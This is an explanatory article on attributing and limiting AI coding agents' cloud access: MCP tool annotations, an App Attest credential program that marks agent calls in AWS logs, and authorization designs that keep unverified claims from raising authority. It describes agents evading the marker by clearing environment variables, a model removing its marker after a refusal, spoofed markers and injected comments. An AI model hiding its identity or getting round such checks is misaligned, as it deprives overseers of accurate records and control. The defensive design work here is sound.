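The specification from Model Context Protocol (2025) requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use such a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". A March post from Model Context Protocol (2026) addresses this question by distinguishing hints, which are still useful if some servers get them wrong, from contracts. If a proposed annotation has value only when it is true, the post recommends enforcing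 the property in the authorization layer, the network connection or the runtime instead.

Clients apply the rule loosely. Many servers have no annotations, clients differ in how strictly they follow the defaults, and most treat a user's decision to install a server as proof that the server is trustworthy. That decision can become outdated because a server's tools can change. The OpenID Foundation describes demonstrations in which a harmless-looking tool, such as one that supplies a random fact each day, later began stealing data.

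Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* proposes a curated registry whose reviewers compare each annotation with the server's source code. A client could then rely on the reviewers instead of the server's developer. If the server runs on someone else's machine, the client also needs attestation to show that the machine is running the code the reviewers read.

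### An attested program that reads an unattested variable

Steele's December 1 demonstration combines strong and weak evidence in one log entry. It is meant for laptops where an engineer and an agent share the same AWS access.

The demonstration relies on App Attest, which Apple added to the Mac with macOS 27 this year. It lets an application produce a statement that a remote service can cryptographically verify came from an unaltered copy of that application. Suppose an engineer asks the coding agent Amp to list some files on AWS.

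1. Amp starts the AWS command-line tool. It also sets `AMP_THREAD_ID`, an environment variable, which is a named value that a program passes to the programs it starts. Claude Code and Codex set similar variables.
2. The AWS tool calls Steele's credential program, which looks for these variables and finds Amp's.
3. The credential program reports this to the company's identity provider. App Attest gives the provider a way to verify that the report came from the genuine program. The program also connects with a private key in the Mac's Secure Enclave, a protected part of its hardware, and no other application can use that key.
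4. The identity provider signs a token that names the user, the agent and the conversation.
5. AWS accepts the token, issues credentials and copies these details into its log.

Before App Attest, an agent could have replaced the credential program with one that always reported a human user. Steele also encrypts the credentials the program stores on disk and ties the encryption to the result of the check, so credentials stored for the engineer do not decrypt when the program has detected an agent.

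The log entry includes these lines:

```
"agent":          "amp"
"agent_evidence": "env"
```

The value "env" means that the agent's name came from an environment variable. App Attest protects the program that reads the variable, but not the variable itself. Steele acknowledges that a malicious agent could start the AWS tool with a clean environment and detach it from its parent process, and describes the detection as "best-effort". A hijacked agent could do the same. If the malicious comment on the billing test included a shell command that cleared the variables first, the credential program would accurately report that it had found no agent.

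The variable can also make a call look like an agent's when it isn't. Malware on the laptop could set `AMP_THREAD_ID` to the ID of a real conversation to make its own calls appear to come from Amp. A command that an engineer types in a terminal that an agent opened may also inherit the variable.

### Why the result suits attribution better than enforcement

Suppose a company's laptops send AWS 1,000 requests a day, 700 from agents and 300 from engineers, and the variable is still present in 98% of the agents' requests. The log marks 686 requests as an agent's and leaves 314 unmarked, of which 14 came from agents. An investigator who assumes that an unmarked request came from a person will be wrong about 4% of the time. That is accurate enough to start investigating who deleted a storage bucket, and the investigator can compare the answer with the agent's conversation history.

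These figures are invented, but the problem for enforcement does not depend on them. They describe agents with no reason to hide. A hostile agent can choose to be among the 14 every time, so high average accuracy does not protect against it.

Steele notes that an AWS policy could use the new fields to let an engineer read certain files but deny them to an agent working for that engineer. Such a policy would stop an agent that had misunderstood its task, which is probably more common than an attack, but not a hijacked agent that cleared its environment. Steele says the design is meant more to improve operations than to tighten security, and warns that an AI wrote all the code and nobody has reviewed it closely.

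### Letting self-reports lower authority but never raise it

One way to use unverified fields safely is to let them remove permissions and never add any. Let V be the set of permissions that verified evidence supports, and let L(m) be the limit that a policy attaches to the self-reported metadata m. Then

authority = V ∩ L(m)

The result is always within V, whatever the metadata contains. For the billing repair on a managed laptop, V lets the agent read "billing" and "shared" and propose a change. A false `runtime: sandbox` gives it no further permissions. If the harness reports that the agent has read comments from strangers, the token service can withdraw access to "shared" until the engineer approves it. If that report is wrong, the only harm is a short delay.

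The same rule applies to tool annotations. A client can safely act on `destructiveHint: true` from an unknown server, because the worst outcome is an unnecessary warning. It should ignore `readOnlyHint: true` from that server, because acting on it would remove a confirmation prompt.

Lowering an agent's authority can itself be an attack, though. Suppose a company runs an agent that disables stolen accounts, and its policy suspends any agent whose pod has the label `risk: high`. An intruder who could edit labels could suspend the agent just before using a stolen account. The company therefore has to control who can edit even the fields that can only reduce an agent's authority.

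The rule's larger weakness is that it gives agents a reason not to identify themselves. If a policy refuses writes to requests that carry an agent's marker, an agent that clears the marker keeps the engineer's access. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a model trying to finish a task might read the refusal, notice the marker and remove it. Developers of agents would also have a reason to stop setting the marker, since their customers would see fewer refusals. Administrators would then lose the marker from their logs as well.

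### Treating missing evidence as the lowest tier

The usual remedy for missing information is to give the request the least authority. But if a missing `runtime` field puts the agent in the lowest tier and writing `runtime: sandbox` lifts it out, the agent can still raise its authority with an unverified claim. The lowest tier therefore has to apply whenever *verified* evidence is missing, whatever the self-reported fields contain.

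On a laptop, this means that a request without an agent's marker should get no more access than one with it. An engineer who needs more access has to supply evidence of being physically present, such as a fingerprint. Steele suggests adding the Mac's Touch ID sensor for sensitive roles.

| Policy for writing to billing | Agent that keeps its marker | Agent that clears its marker | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
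| Refuse requests with an agent's marker | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Refuse requests without a fresh fingerprint | Refused | Refused | Allowed after touching the sensor |

Under the fingerprint policy, an agent gains nothing by hiding, so the company can still log the marker. The policy takes some of the engineer's time, and a hijacked agent could still make its request when the engineer expects a prompt. The company could limit both problems by requiring a fingerprint only for writes and deletions and showing the exact action beside the prompt.

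MCP's defaults work similarly. Clients assume that a tool without annotations may destroy data, so a server's developer loses nothing by setting `destructiveHint: true`. Setting it to false benefits the developer by reducing warnings, so the client has to trust the server before acting on that value.

### Recording the source beside the value

Amp's name passes through an attested program, an encrypted connection and a signed token before it reaches the AWS log. These steps preserve the name but don't verify it. Without the `agent_evidence` field, an administrator could reasonably conclude that AWS or the identity provider had verified the name. The log entry also contains the laptop's serial number, but it has no similar field showing how the program obtained that number, so a reader has to look elsewhere to find out.

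A company could record a source for every claim it stores about an agent. For the billing repair on a company server, the entry might read:

```
"image":   { "value": "sha256:…",     "source": "node daemon" }
"runtime": { "value": "sandbox",      "source": "pod label" }
"agent":   { "value": "repair-agent", "source": "client software" }
```

An administrator reading this can see that the daemon observed the image, while "sandbox" is only a deployer's description. Policies can also depend on a value's source. For example, the token service could grant write access based on `runtime` only if the platform or the hardware supplied the value, and otherwise use it only to restrict access.

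The software that receives a claim has to fill in the claim's source. If the sender could write "source: hardware", the source would be one more self-reported field. The source also has to stay with the value when the claim is passed on. If the token service copies `runtime: sandbox` from a label into a token and signs it without the source, the repository service receives a claim signed by an issuer it trusts, with no record that the value came from a label.

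### Reasons to keep unverified metadata

No one should grant access based on these fields, but they are still worth keeping because they take almost no effort. Amp, Claude Code and Codex already set their variables, and Steele observes that agents are generally not malicious and do not try to hide. In Steele's log entry, the user-agent string mentions only the AWS command-line tool, so the environment variable is the only sign that Amp was involved.

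Without an agent's own statement, there is often no record that an agent acted. Members of the OpenID Foundation's working group report that assistants at private equity firms open confidential files under partners' logins, and that insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs attribute all of this work to people. A marker would still identify most of the agents' actions, even if an attacker could remove it.

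False statements can also help an investigator, because they can contradict other evidence. Somebody should investigate if the harness reports a laptop while the platform reports a server, or if one conversation number appears on two laptops at once.

Unverified fields can also help prevent accidents if a policy combines them with stronger evidence. One example, from Model Context Protocol's March post, is a policy that blocks tools that reach outside parties once a session has read private data. The client can use annotations to identify which tools to block, while network controls stop a tool whose annotation is false. Clients make little use of annotations to help people understand tools, according to the post. No MCP client lets users filter tools by annotation, and the closest equivalent in production is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users have switched on.

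In the billing repair, the company could store the agent's conversation number with every proposed change. A reviewer who found a weakened security check could then open that conversation and see which comment the agent had read just before the edit.
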